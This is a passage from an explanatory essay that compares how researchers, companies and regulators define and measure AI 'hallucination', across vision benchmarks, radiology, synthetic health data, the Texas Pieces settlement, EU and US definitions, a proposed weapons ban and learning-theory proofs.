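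Results from the same benchmark may not be comparable either. HalluLens generates new questions for each evaluation so that models can't memorise them. *Lost in Diffusion* also used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write the questions and judge the answers, in place of the original Llama models.

### Yes-or-no questions about pictures

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and replies in text. It is a generative model, and if a user asks it to describe a photograph, it may mention a dog that isn't there. POPE, a popular benchmark, instead asks whether a particular object is in the picture and accepts only "yes" or "no". This makes the model act as a classifier, and a hallucination becomes a false positive. The rate is then

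wrong "yes" answers / all questions about absent objects

A wrong "yes" involves little fabrication, because the question already names the object and the answer adds no position, colour or shape. The rate also doesn't count objects the model misses, so a model that always answered "no" would have a rate of zero.

POPE uses photographs from MSCOCO, a collection with labels for 80 kinds of object. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) argue in *DASH* that this range is too narrow to reveal systematic errors, where a group of similar pictures misleads the model. They built an automatic search for such groups and ran it on three models and 380 kinds of object.

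For each object, a language model first writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might mislead the model under test without containing the object. The search can use these descriptions directly or turn them into artificial images. In the second case, it adjusts each image to minimise

−ln P(model says "yes") − ln(1 − P(detector finds the object))

The second probability comes from a separate object detector. If the model's probability of answering "yes" is 0.9 and the detector's probability for the object is 0.05, the total is about 0.16. If the detector's probability is also 0.9, the total is about 2.4. The formula therefore favours images that lead the model to answer "yes" when the object is absent.

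The program then looks for similar real pictures in a web collection of billions of images. It keeps those where the model answers "yes" and the detector finds nothing, searches for more pictures like them, and groups the results. Augustin and colleagues found more than 19,000 groups, containing about 950,000 images. Some associations are easy to understand, such as reporting a fireboat in pictures of water cannons, which often appear in photographs of fireboats. More strangely, one model reported a leopard in pictures of beads, perhaps because "leopard beads" exist, and another reported a dam in pictures of cartoon frogs.

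DASH also found many wrong labels in POPE, a problem that detector test sets share. In a check of 137 cases where the model PaliGemma answered "yes" and the object was labeled absent, the object was present in 25.5% and another 22.6% were ambiguous, so only about half were clearly model errors. DASH's own automatic labels were more accurate, but in a sample of its images, 5.2% contained the object they were supposed to lack and 7.8% were ambiguous.

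Wrong labels matter more as models improve. If 20 of 1,000 objects labeled absent are actually present, a perfect model will answer "yes" to those 20 and have a measured hallucination rate of 2%. Three recent models in the paper had false-positive rates of 3% to 5% on POPE, and wrong labels could account for much of that.

Augustin and colleagues made DASH-B, a harder benchmark than POPE, from images that two people had checked. PaliGemma 2's false-positive rate was 2.7% on POPE and 59.1% on DASH-B. Neither figure shows how often the model would be wrong in ordinary use, because POPE covers few kinds of object and DASH-B consists of pictures that had fooled other models.

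The wording of the question also changes the rate. On images that DASH found, the original PaliGemma wrongly answered "yes" 72% of the time on average across 11 wordings, but 31% of the time when the question was worded like one from its training.

### Hallucinations and wrong diagnoses

A model that interprets medical scans can misread an image the way a radiologist might, and some studies count such mistakes as hallucinations. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, on 180 X-ray, CT and MRI images between December 2024 and March 2025. Each model interpreted every image twice, once alone and once with details such as the patient's age and symptoms, for a total of 2,520 assessments.

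Two radiologists checked for fabrications, which were reported findings absent from the image, and misidentifications, which were mistakes about the type of scan or the part of the body. An assessment with at least one of these errors counted as a hallucination, and 1,875 assessments (74.4%) met that definition.

Many of these 1,875 hallucinations were probably ordinary diagnostic errors. The models gave the right diagnosis in only 436 assessments. Even if all 436 contained a hallucination, the other 1,439 hallucinations (77%) came with a wrong diagnosis.

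The wrong diagnosis was not necessarily the hallucination each time, but the definition makes the two hard to separate. In one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT-4o reported a compression fracture in a scan of a normal spine. The radiologists called this a fabricated finding, but it is also a false-positive diagnosis, an error human readers also make. The study had no human readers for comparison.

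The prompts may have raised the rate. Both asked for the most likely diagnosis, which could lead the model to name a disease even when the image is normal. The prompt with patient details also asked which finding had led to the diagnosis, so a model that gave a wrong diagnosis had to give evidence for it. Still, when Gemini 2.0 had patient details, it gave 115 wrong diagnoses but hallucinated in only 78 assessments, so at least 37 of the wrong diagnoses involved no hallucination.

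Without patient details, the models hallucinated in 1,026 of 1,260 assessments, or 81.4%, though the paper incorrectly gives 83.5% in one place. The paper also counts four refusals to interpret a scan as misidentifications, which its definition treats as hallucinations. AA-Omniscience would count such refusals as declining to answer, which lowers the hallucination rate.

### Synthetic patients with no real match

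To make synthetic patient data, researchers train a generative model on real health records and sample new rows from it, hoping to preserve the statistical patterns without exposing anyone's private details. Every row is invented on purpose. In *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues (2025) asked how many of these rows are hallucinations.

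The researchers treated each of 12 large datasets as a complete population and made 6,354 versions of them with different sets of columns. They trained seven kinds of generator on a sample of 10,000 records from each version. After grouping numerical values into ranges, they counted a synthetic record as a hallucination if it had no exact match in the population. The median hallucination rate was 99.1%.

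This is less alarming than it sounds, because a real patient who arrived the following week would often have no match in a detailed table either. A table with 40 yes-or-no columns allows about 1.1 trillion combinations, so a population of a million people can contain fewer than one in a million of them. Columns for diagnoses or medicines have many more than two possible values, which raises the number of combinations further.

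The definition covers both impossible records, such as a woman with prostate cancer, and plausible ones, such as a man with breast cancer in a population where no man has it. A rate of zero would not be ideal, because it would mean that every synthetic record matched a real person's, which could reveal private information.

Pilgram and colleagues checked whether hallucinations do harm by training prediction models on the synthetic records and testing them on real patients. They measured accuracy as the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with the outcome than to one without it. An accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

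Training on synthetic data reduced accuracy, sometimes by a lot. On California hospital records, a method based on decision trees scored 0.810 after training on real data and typically 0.666 after training on synthetic data. A neural network's score fell much less, from 0.854 to 0.824.

But the hallucination rate predicted almost none of the variation in accuracy. In 11 of 14 combinations of generator and prediction method, it had no significant effect. The largest significant effect was a drop in accuracy of 0.0002 per percentage point, so going from no hallucinations to 100% would lower accuracy by only 0.02. This estimate comes from a fifth of the trained generators, because the rates in the other populations hardly varied.

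Pilgram and colleagues suggest that most mismatches involve details that don't matter for the prediction. A record might combine a postcode and an admission date that never occurred together, yet still link age and diagnosis to survival correctly. The results would probably be less reassuring for a task that depends on individual records, such as matching synthetic patients with real ones in a drug trial.

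### One error rate for several kinds of error

Research on text often combines different errors too. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 91 papers about text models with "hallucination" in their titles, from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 36 defined hallucination as any factual error, 32 as a confident or plausible error, 19 as a departure from a source, and four as an inconsistency within one response. In 55 of the papers, researchers treated all wrong outputs alike. Kim and colleagues conclude that most papers measure "one undifferentiated error rate".

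They also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. All but one agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did.

The review categorizes papers roughly. It lists HalluLens among the papers that count any factual error as a hallucination, although Bang and colleagues explicitly reject that definition. The general conclusion doesn't depend on one paper, but the exact percentages should be read with some caution.

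Kim and colleagues propose limiting "hallucination" to wrong answers that express no doubt. They then sort errors by asking the same question again in about ten different ways:

- If any version gets the right answer, the error is a semantic illusion. The name comes from people who say that Moses took two of each animal onto the ark, though they know it was Noah.
- If every version gets a wrong answer without any expression of doubt, the error is a confabulation.
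- If no version gets the right answer but at least one gets a reply such as "I don't know", the result is expressed uncertainty, which they don't count as hallucination.

They tried this on two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The table shows how they classified questions that the models initially failed to answer correctly.

| Instructions in the repeated questions | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
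|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| One more instruction, allowing "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Allowing "I don't know" reduced the share counted as hallucinations from 98% to 68%, partly because of how the labels work. A model might confidently give a false date in its first answer and in nine repetitions, then say "I don't know" in the tenth. The label would then be expressed uncertainty, even though the person who asked the original question received a confident falsehood.

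The categories are still useful because they help predict which errors researchers can correct. Uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, compared with 4% of the confabulations. These methods also gave higher hallucination scores, on average, to answers that expressed uncertainty than to either kind of hallucination. A detector could therefore look effective largely because it flags answers that already express doubt.

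### What makes two rates comparable

Readers can't compare the hallucination rates in two reports from the percentages alone. The most useful addition is separate counts of right, partly right, wrong, declined and unusable answers, because readers can then calculate the rate with any denominator. In the tests by Augustin and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o-mini gave a usable reply for only 77.5% of POPE's images, and its false-positive rate covers only those images.

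Hallucination rates must also use the same unit to be comparable. If each finding in a radiology report has a 10% chance of being false, and the errors are independent, a report with five findings has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of containing at least one false finding. A model could therefore lower its rate per report just by writing shorter reports.

Each report should state what makes an output wrong, such as a conflict with the world, a source document, the training data or a list of real patients. It should explain who or what judged the outputs, how the researchers chose the test cases and how many labels they found wrong. It should also give the exact instructions, including whether the model could decline or use a search engine.

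A hallucination rate should be reported with a second measure that gets worse when a model avoids errors by saying less. For factual questions, this could be the share of all questions answered correctly, and for pictures, the share of objects in the picture that the model finds. For reconstructed scans, it could be the share of real lesions that remain visible, rather than an average image-quality score, which can stay high even when the software adds false vessels.

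Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its GPT-6 Astra, and that accuracy did not fall. Together, these results mean that the number of wrong answers must have dropped by at least 44%. The lower hallucination rate alone would not show that Astra gave fewer wrong answers, because a model that gets fewer questions right has more chances to be wrong.

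## What laws and regulators call these errors

Companies also quote hallucination rates in advertisements, where a misleading figure can break the law. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies over the hallucination rate it had advertised for its generative AI, which summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff.

### The Pieces Technologies settlement

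The Office of the Texas Attorney General announced that at least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the healthcare AI firm Pieces their patients' data in real time. Pieces had called its products "highly accurate" and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. According to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024), it also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" with the same limit. The investigation found that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals.

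The rate is hard to interpret without knowing what Pieces counted. A hospital that produces 1,000 summaries a day, each containing 50 statements, would get one severe hallucination every 100 days if the rate were 1 in 100,000 summaries, but one every two days if it were 1 in 100,000 statements.

The word "severe" could also leave out many errors. If reviewers class 1 in 100 false statements as severe, and 1 in 100,000 statements overall is severe, then 1 in 1,000 statements is false. The same hospital would get 50 false statements a day.

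A rate this low takes a lot of checking to establish. If the true rate is r, the chance of finding no severe hallucination in n independent outputs is

(1 − r)ⁿ

To support its claim at the usual 95% level of confidence, Pieces would have had to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe hallucinations. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000 outputs, the chance of finding none wouldn't fall to 5% until it had checked about that many. At two minutes per output, that is 10,000 hours of work.

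The attorney general acted under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a consumer protection law with civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Pieces said the settlement involved no financial penalty. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* reports that the company agreed to disclose the true accuracy of its products and make sure hospital staff know how far to rely on them. The settlement also requires Pieces to explain what any advertised measure of its outputs means and how the company calculated it, which would answer most of the questions above.

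Pieces denied wrongdoing. It told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the rate was the "sole focus" of the agreement. The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces can ask the attorney general to end it after one. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the rate was accurate.

An accurate hallucination rate could still exclude a dangerous kind of error. Privacy World defines a hallucination as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content". This definition wouldn't count a summary's omission of a patient's penicillin allergy, because an omission isn't a false statement.

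### Definitions from US agencies

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, uses the same phrase in its voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). NIST calls these errors "confabulation" and treats "hallucination" as a colloquial name. In a footnote, it reports complaints that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to software. "Confabulation" has much the same problem, because doctors use it for patients who fill gaps in their memory with false recollections.

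The guide gives two definitions of confabulation that don't quite match. The shorter one covers only false content that is confidently stated. The longer one also covers outputs that diverge from the user's input or contradict something the model generated earlier. If a summary adds a true detail that its source doesn't mention, that detail is a confabulation only under the longer definition.

Both definitions cover only generative AI, so they exclude a gun detector's false alarm. Errors in reconstructed scans are harder to classify. NIST takes its definition of generative AI from a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order describes models that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" to produce synthetic content. A neural network that reconstructs brain images could fit that description. But NIST generally uses "generative AI" to mean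 foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, and most reconstruction software performs only one.

NIST also notes that false content is mainly a problem in text, because people often want invented content in pictures, audio and video. That reason applies to illustrations but not to medical scans.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office defines hallucination more narrowly in its AI lexicon, as an "inaccurate but plausible-sounding term or phrase" from a large language model. This definition excludes a false blood vessel in a scan, and even a false object in a picture from an image generator. The lexicon cites IBM's *What are AI hallucinations?* as its source, though that article also applies the word to a misread medical image.

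The international vocabulary for AI, ISO/IEC 22989, doesn't settle the question. Its 2022 edition came out before ChatGPT and has no entry for hallucination.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that reconstructs scans. The DREAM report on nuclear medicine points out that the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices doesn't mention hallucination. The FDA reviews each device for a stated use. For most reconstruction software, the manufacturer has to show that the product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market, and an erased lesion matters to that comparison whatever the error is called.

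### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bases many of its requirements on what a system is for. It applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU wherever they are headquartered, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Act imposes extra duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include some medical devices. A legal commentary, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, lists these duties as managing risks, controlling data quality, allowing for human oversight and ensuring that the system is accurate, robust and secure.

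Article 15 sets out the duty of accuracy and robustness without using the word "hallucination". It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must state that level and the metrics used in the instructions. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, both within it and in its surroundings. The article can therefore cover a fabricated blood vessel, a missed tumour and a false signal from a sensor. It applies equally to generative models, regressors and classifiers.

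Software built into a product may count as high-risk if it is a "safety component". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, ties this term to the software's intended purpose. For example, a factory might use the same depth-estimation program to stop one robot arm before it hits a person and to help another sort boxes faster. The program might detect the same phantom obstacle in both robots, but it has a safety function only in the first.

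This approach has its own weakness, because the provider decides the intended purpose. A company could describe a program as a convenience even though workers rely on it for protection.

The high-risk duties were not yet in force in December 2026. The amendment that postponed them took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Tech Jacks Solutions, working from the provisionally agreed text, gives December 2, 2027 as the new deadline for systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring. In *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, describes the new deadlines as one of the main changes and says the Act keeps its risk-based approach.

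The delay was partly because technical standards for high-risk systems were late. These standards matter because "accuracy" can be as ambiguous as "hallucination". For example, a weapons detector that never sounds an alarm can score nearly 100% on accuracy.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

"Hallucinate" does appear in the EU's code of practice, which developers of general-purpose AI models can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. Companies that sign that part agree to look for large-scale risks from the most capable models, called systemic risks, and to decide whether those risks are acceptable before releasing a model.

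The chapter's list of possible sources of risk includes a tendency "to 'hallucinate', to produce misinformation, or to obscure sources of information". The drafters put "hallucinate" in quotation marks and did not define it in the glossary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the tendency to hallucinate as an example of what companies must examine besides a model's capabilities.

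The missing definition probably does little harm here, because the list is not exhaustive and includes "lack of performance reliability" as a separate item. A company therefore can't avoid examining an error by arguing that it isn't a hallucination. But two companies could measure the tendency differently and report rates that nobody can compare.

The chapter also covers very few companies. The European Commission says it is relevant only to a "small number of providers of the most advanced models". The people who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such providers. Companies that make school gun detectors or programs that reconstruct MRI scans would not be among them unless they also developed such a model.

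### A proposed ban on generative AI in weapons

The definition of "hallucination" would matter more under a proposal by Cummings, the engineer who applies the term to the false detections of driverless cars. She wants government agencies and other organisations to prohibit generative AI from controlling, directing, guiding or governing any weapon until researchers can model and predict hallucinations. She also wants developers to have access to real-world test sites before the ban ends.

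She argues in part that hallucinations are common, citing rates of 28.6% for GPT-4 in scientific writing and 58% for ChatGPT 4 in legal analysis. These figures show that the models were unreliable at those tasks, but they don't measure how often a weapon system would make a dangerous mistake. She acknowledges that there is no public data on generative AI in weapons.

She also doubts that human supervision would be enough. People who receive many false reports under time pressure can become overloaded and start accepting the software's recommendations without question. Generative AI has also had much less military testing than earlier technology. By her count, the US military spent 30 years developing drones before first deploying them, four years on self-driving vehicles, and none on generative AI.

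Most of these reasons apply to classifiers too. One of Cummings's examples is a classifier's error, in which a drone labels a truck as a tank with high confidence. She says such mistakes are why the US Department of Defense insists on human involvement in weapon systems that contain AI. She also says nobody knows when self-driving cars will hallucinate, and calls for a national research programme on hallucinations in every kind of neural network. Yet she would allow older kinds of AI to operate under human supervision, but ban generative AI from controlling weapons.

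She partly justifies the difference by saying that generative AI is especially non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. But engineers can remove most of this variation by setting a language model to choose the most probable token every time. The model would still make mistakes, and would make the same ones more consistently. Repeatable outputs don't make errors predictable, either. A classifier may label a certain kind of truck as a tank every time, but its engineers won't know this until they test it on one.

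A better argument for limiting the ban to generative AI is that a generative model can produce vastly more outputs. Suppose a classifier must label each vehicle either "tank" or "truck". It can make only two mistakes, and engineers can estimate how often it makes each by showing it thousands of pictures of both. Now suppose a language model writes an attack plan of 100 tokens, choosing each from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of possible plans is

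50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

No test could cover more than a tiny fraction of these. A single wrong coordinate in an otherwise sensible plan could kill the wrong people. Unlike a classifier, the model can also generate a persuasive justification for its mistake, and NIST warns that false reasoning or citations can lead people to trust a wrong answer.

This is a good reason for stricter rules, but it doesn't match the ban's scope exactly. The ban would still cover a language model restricted to answering "tank" or "truck", even though that model would have as few possible outputs as the classifier. It would not cover a regressor that plans a drone's whole flight path, which has an enormous number of possible outputs. Limiting the outputs also doesn't limit the inputs. Even the two-label classifier may encounter a vehicle unlike any in its tests, just as the detectors trained without elephants encountered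 one and labelled it a horse.

Cummings's ban on generative AI in weapons would end when researchers can predict hallucinations, so its length depends on what "hallucination" means. Under the Chief Digital and AI Office's definition, researchers would need to predict only when language models will produce false phrases. But Cummings also uses the word for predictive errors in all neural networks. If the condition has that meaning, the ban on generative AI would continue until researchers could also predict when a classifier will mistake a truck for a tank.

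Either way, the condition needs a threshold. A method that predicts 90 out of 100 hallucinations still misses ten, and Cummings doesn't say how many misses would be acceptable. It would be clearer to set a maximum rate at which a weapon may select the wrong target and measure it in realistic conditions. The test sites she proposes could provide those measurements for any kind of software. They would also help with an objection she takes seriously, that neural networks can't become reliable without experience of real conditions.

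### Has the word misled regulators?

Regulators' use of the word "hallucination" has caused very little documented harm. The Pieces case comes closest, but the main problem there was an unclear rate. The Office of the Texas Attorney General used "error rate" and "severe hallucination rate" as alternatives in its announcement. If Pieces had advertised a "severe error rate" of 1 in 100,000, hospitals would have had the same questions.

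Investigators and lawyers can often avoid the word "hallucination" by describing what happened. The US investigation of Teslas concerned unexpected braking, so it could cover a faulty map or a low braking threshold as well as a false detection. The students suing over the false gun alarm at Kenwood High School allege unreasonable searches and false imprisonment, claims that don't depend on whether the software hallucinated.

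The lack of documented harm is only weak evidence that the word is safe to use in regulation. NIST's guide and the EU's code are voluntary, and the EU's duties for high-risk systems have not begun to apply, so a definition has had few chances to cause harm.

Differing definitions are most likely to cause problems when a rule or contract limits hallucinations but no other errors. Suppose a hospital buys software for reconstructing scans under a contract that requires a hallucination rate below 1%. Under the Pentagon's definition, the software would pass automatically because it produces no words. Under the DREAM report's definition, erased lesions wouldn't count. Setting separate limits on false structures and missing lesions would avoid both problems.

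## Whether one definition can cover the cases

A hospital that sets separate limits on false structures and missing lesions doesn't need to define hallucination. Anyone who wants to compare errors across chatbots, scanners, forecasts and alarms does need a definition, and it has to cope with cases as different as these:

| Case | Did the model add content? | Did the input support it? | Was the input familiar? | Did the system state its confidence? | Where the fault arose | What would help |
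|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court case invented by a chatbot | Yes | No | Familiar kind of question, rare fact | Only through its assured tone | Gaps in what the model learned | Looking the case up, or answering "I don't know" |
| False vessel in a fast MRI scan | Yes | No | Often | No | The prior, where data were missing or spoiled | More measurements |
| Lesion erased from a scan | Depends on what fills the gap | No | Sometimes | No | The prior, where data were missing | More measurements |
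| AlphaFold 3's false helix | Yes | No | Often not | Yes, usually low | Training mostly on folded proteins | Loose loops in the training data |
| AlphaFold 2's false coil | Yes | Doubtful | No | Yes, often high | Extrapolation | Checking the chemistry of the structure |
| Pit predicted from a chalk drawing | Yes | Yes, misleadingly | No | No | The prior about shading | A second camera, or training on such drawings |
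| Typhoon blurred out of a forecast | No | Nothing to support | Fairly | No | Training that rewards averages | An ensemble of sharp forecasts |
| Elephant labelled "horse" | Only a label | Partly | No | Yes, 0.93 | No label for unlisted objects | An "unknown object" label |
| Saddle reported on a bicycle without one | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, a score | The prior about bicycles | Training that penalises such reports |
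| Giant fly in a car's all-round view | No | Yes | Probably not | Not known | The camera lens | A clean lens |
| Gun alert at Kenwood High School | Only a label | Partly | Not known | Yes, allegedly 90% | The detector, glare or both | Human checks, better lighting |

The only property in the table that all these outputs share is that they were wrong or misleading. A definition that covers every row therefore has to distinguish hallucination from error, and a narrower one needs a reason for leaving out the other rows.

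### How writing falsehoods relates to recognising them

The best argument for a broad concept comes from learning theory. "Why Language Models Hallucinate", an OpenAI paper by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, proves that a text model that can't tell true statements from false ones will also generate false ones, at least until engineers train it to hold back. If generators and classifiers fail for the same reasons, one definition may cover both a birthday invented by a chatbot and an elephant mislabelled by an image classifier.

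Their opening example is Kalai's own birthday. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the date three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

The proof starts with a set of plausible statements, of which |V| are valid and |E| are errors. A base model, trained only to imitate text, generates each statement with some probability. Its error rate, err, is the share of its outputs that are errors.

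The same model can also act as a classifier. It accepts a statement as valid if its probability of generating that statement is above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. Half of the test for this classifier consists of valid statements, which appear as often as they do in the kind of text the model learned from. The other half consists of errors picked at random. The share of the test that the classifier gets wrong is err_iiv (for "is it valid"). The theorem is

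err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model generates statements that the classifier accepts and how often such statements occur in the training text. The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, but it holds for a base model of any design.

Suppose 1,000 people's birthdays are equally likely to come up in a certain kind of text, but the model's training data mentioned only 800 of them. Ignoring leap years, there are 1,000 true claims about these birthdays and 364,000 false ones. The model generates the right date for each of the 800 people with probability 1/1,000. It has no information about the other 200 birthdays, so for each of those people it divides the same 1/1,000 equally among 365 dates.

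Each of those dates gets a probability of 1/365,000, just below the cut-off of 1/364,000. The classifier therefore rejects every date for the 200 people, including the right ones. It is wrong about 20% of the true claims and none of the false ones, so err_iiv is 10%. The claims it accepts make up 80% of both the text and the model's output, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives

err ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 1,000/364,000 − 0 ≈ 0.197

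The true error rate is 19.9%, very close to this minimum, because a fifth of the model's outputs are about the 200 people and 364 out of 365 of those are wrong.

If engineers then train the model to say "I don't know" about those 200 people, it still can't recognise their birthdays, so err_iiv is still 10%, but it no longer makes any errors. This is consistent with the theorem because "I don't know" is a valid output that makes up a fifth of what the model generates but never occurs in the text. That raises δ to 0.2, which brings the right-hand side just below zero.

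The team calls δ a measure of miscalibration, but it differs from the kind a security guard might find in a camera's scores. A model that answers "I don't know" can become miscalibrated in this sense because it no longer imitates its training text. Base models tend to have a small δ because their training rewards exact imitation. The team therefore concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. For example, a program that answers from a database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

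For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the team also estimates the error rate from the training data alone. If many facts appear there exactly once, many others probably don't appear at all. Write sr for the number of such one-off facts divided by the number of training examples, N. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that facts appearing only once in the training data make some errors unavoidable, unlike recurring patterns such as grammar. If 20% of the facts appear only once, and the model has a billion training examples and no calibration error, it will get at least 18.9% wrong.

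### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem supports a broad concept because researchers already know a lot about why classifiers fail, and the same causes produce false text. A model may be too crude for its task. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", while a related model that spelled the word out correctly answered 1. The training data may also contain mistakes, or the input may be unfamiliar, as the elephant was.

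But this doesn't make every misclassification a hallucination. The theorem applies to any set of errors. One of the team's examples is an old kind of language model that predicts each word from only the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If "he" and "she" are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. Few people would call a wrong pronoun a hallucination, and the team reserves the word for plausible falsehoods.

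The theorem's classifier is also built from the generator's own probabilities. A gun detector doesn't generate statements, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem doesn't limit how many errors a generator can make, either. In the birthday example, a badly calibrated model could spread half its probability over the 364,000 false claims and the other half over the 1,000 true ones. Each false claim would fall below the cut-off and each true one above it, so the model would classify every claim correctly and still generate falsehoods half the time.

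The team's members don't always use the narrower meaning. In a talk about the OpenAI paper, Vempala, for simplicity, called every invalid output a hallucination. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Horokh and Rizzo's (2026) notes on one of Kalai's lectures, defines hallucination as "false information that a language model outputs", plausible or not. The mathematics works equally well with any of these meanings, so it gives no reason to prefer one.

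The paper's practical advice carries over to other systems only in part. The team argues that text models keep guessing after further training because most tests reward it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know", so a model with a 10% chance of being right gains by answering. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper gives 2, which doesn't match its formula). A model that is 60% sure would then expect to lose 0.6 points by answering:

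0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

An object detector can indicate uncertainty by reporting an "unknown object". But a program that reconstructs scans must give every pixel a value, and AlphaFold must give every atom a position, so they can indicate uncertainty only by adding a warning or a confidence score.

### Definitions that cover nearly every error

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines hallucination more broadly. In its definition, a function f gives the one correct output for every input, and a model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one input wrong. The outputs can be "yes" or "no", so a classifier's ordinary false positives and false negatives count as hallucinations.

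They prove that no model can avoid this for every possible f. They list all the models, at every stage of training, beside a list of all possible questions. They then choose the correct answers so that the answer to the first question differs from the first model's, the answer to the second differs from the second model's, and so on. If the first model answers "yes" to the first question, the second "no" to the second, and the third "yes" to the third, the correct answers are "no", "yes" and "no". Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once.

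The result is less alarming than the paper's title, because the proof defines the correct answers so that the models get them wrong. It doesn't show that the questions people actually ask have such answers. A modified proof makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions, but those could still be very rare. A model that failed only on questions more than a million words long would be wrong on infinitely many, and hardly anyone would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) strengthens the theorem but reaches a more hopeful conclusion.

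Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any output that differs from the one correct output, which doesn't separate it from ordinary error. One of the tasks they list as prone to hallucination is writing out every string of a given length with a two-letter alphabet. There are about 1.1 quadrillion such strings of 50 letters, and a model that ran out of time partway through would have hallucinated by their definition. "I don't know" also differs from the correct output, so it should count too, yet they write that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

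This broad definition is hard to apply to false structures in scans. The two-pixel scanner gives a reading of 10 for both a healthy patient and one with a tumour, so no function of the reading can give the correct image for both. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a deterministic truth. The definition works if the input to f is the patient instead of the reading, but then it also counts every error that starts in the scanner as a hallucination.

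Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to keep some errors separate. They require anyone testing for hallucination to specify a reference world that determines what is true, the part of that world the model can see, and a rule for resolving conflicts between sources. They count an output as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in the reference world.

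Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination if the reference world is the passage, but correct if it is the real world.

The definition separates false claims from bad decisions. In one example, a program has to press "Submit" on a web page that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons. If it reports pressing "Submit", it has hallucinated a button, but if it reads the page correctly and presses "Cancel", it has made a planning error. Similarly, a self-driving car that estimates a 2% chance of an obstacle and brakes to be safe has not hallucinated, even if the road is empty.

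This distinction doesn't help with systems that only report what they find. A classifier's label is its only claim, so every wrong label is a hallucination, including the one in the elephant case. An erased lesion counts if showing clear tissue amounts to claiming that no lesion is there. The giant fly counts if the reference world is the road, but perhaps not if it is the camera image. The gun alert is even harder to classify, because Liu and colleagues would treat "90% likely to be a gun" as a claim about a probability, and one false alarm can't show that a probability was wrong.

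Their formal definition also does not quite match their explanation of it. They describe hallucination as the result of a model's mistaken picture of the world, and exclude cases where a model is uncertain but training has taught it to sound confident. But the formal definition depends only on the output, so a false claim made in such a case still counts as a hallucination, whatever the model's internal picture.

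They also say their framework covers earlier definitions, but this takes some adjustment. An extrinsic hallucination, such as a summary's unsupported remark about arson, makes a claim whose truth is unknown in this framework, so it doesn't count as a hallucination unless the tester treats anything missing from the article being summarized as false.

The framework is more useful as a checklist than as a definition. If one team reports 40% fewer hallucinations and another reports 20% fewer, readers can use it to check whether both teams used the same reference world. This check would be just as useful if both teams called the errors "false claims".

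### Plausible errors in learned simulators

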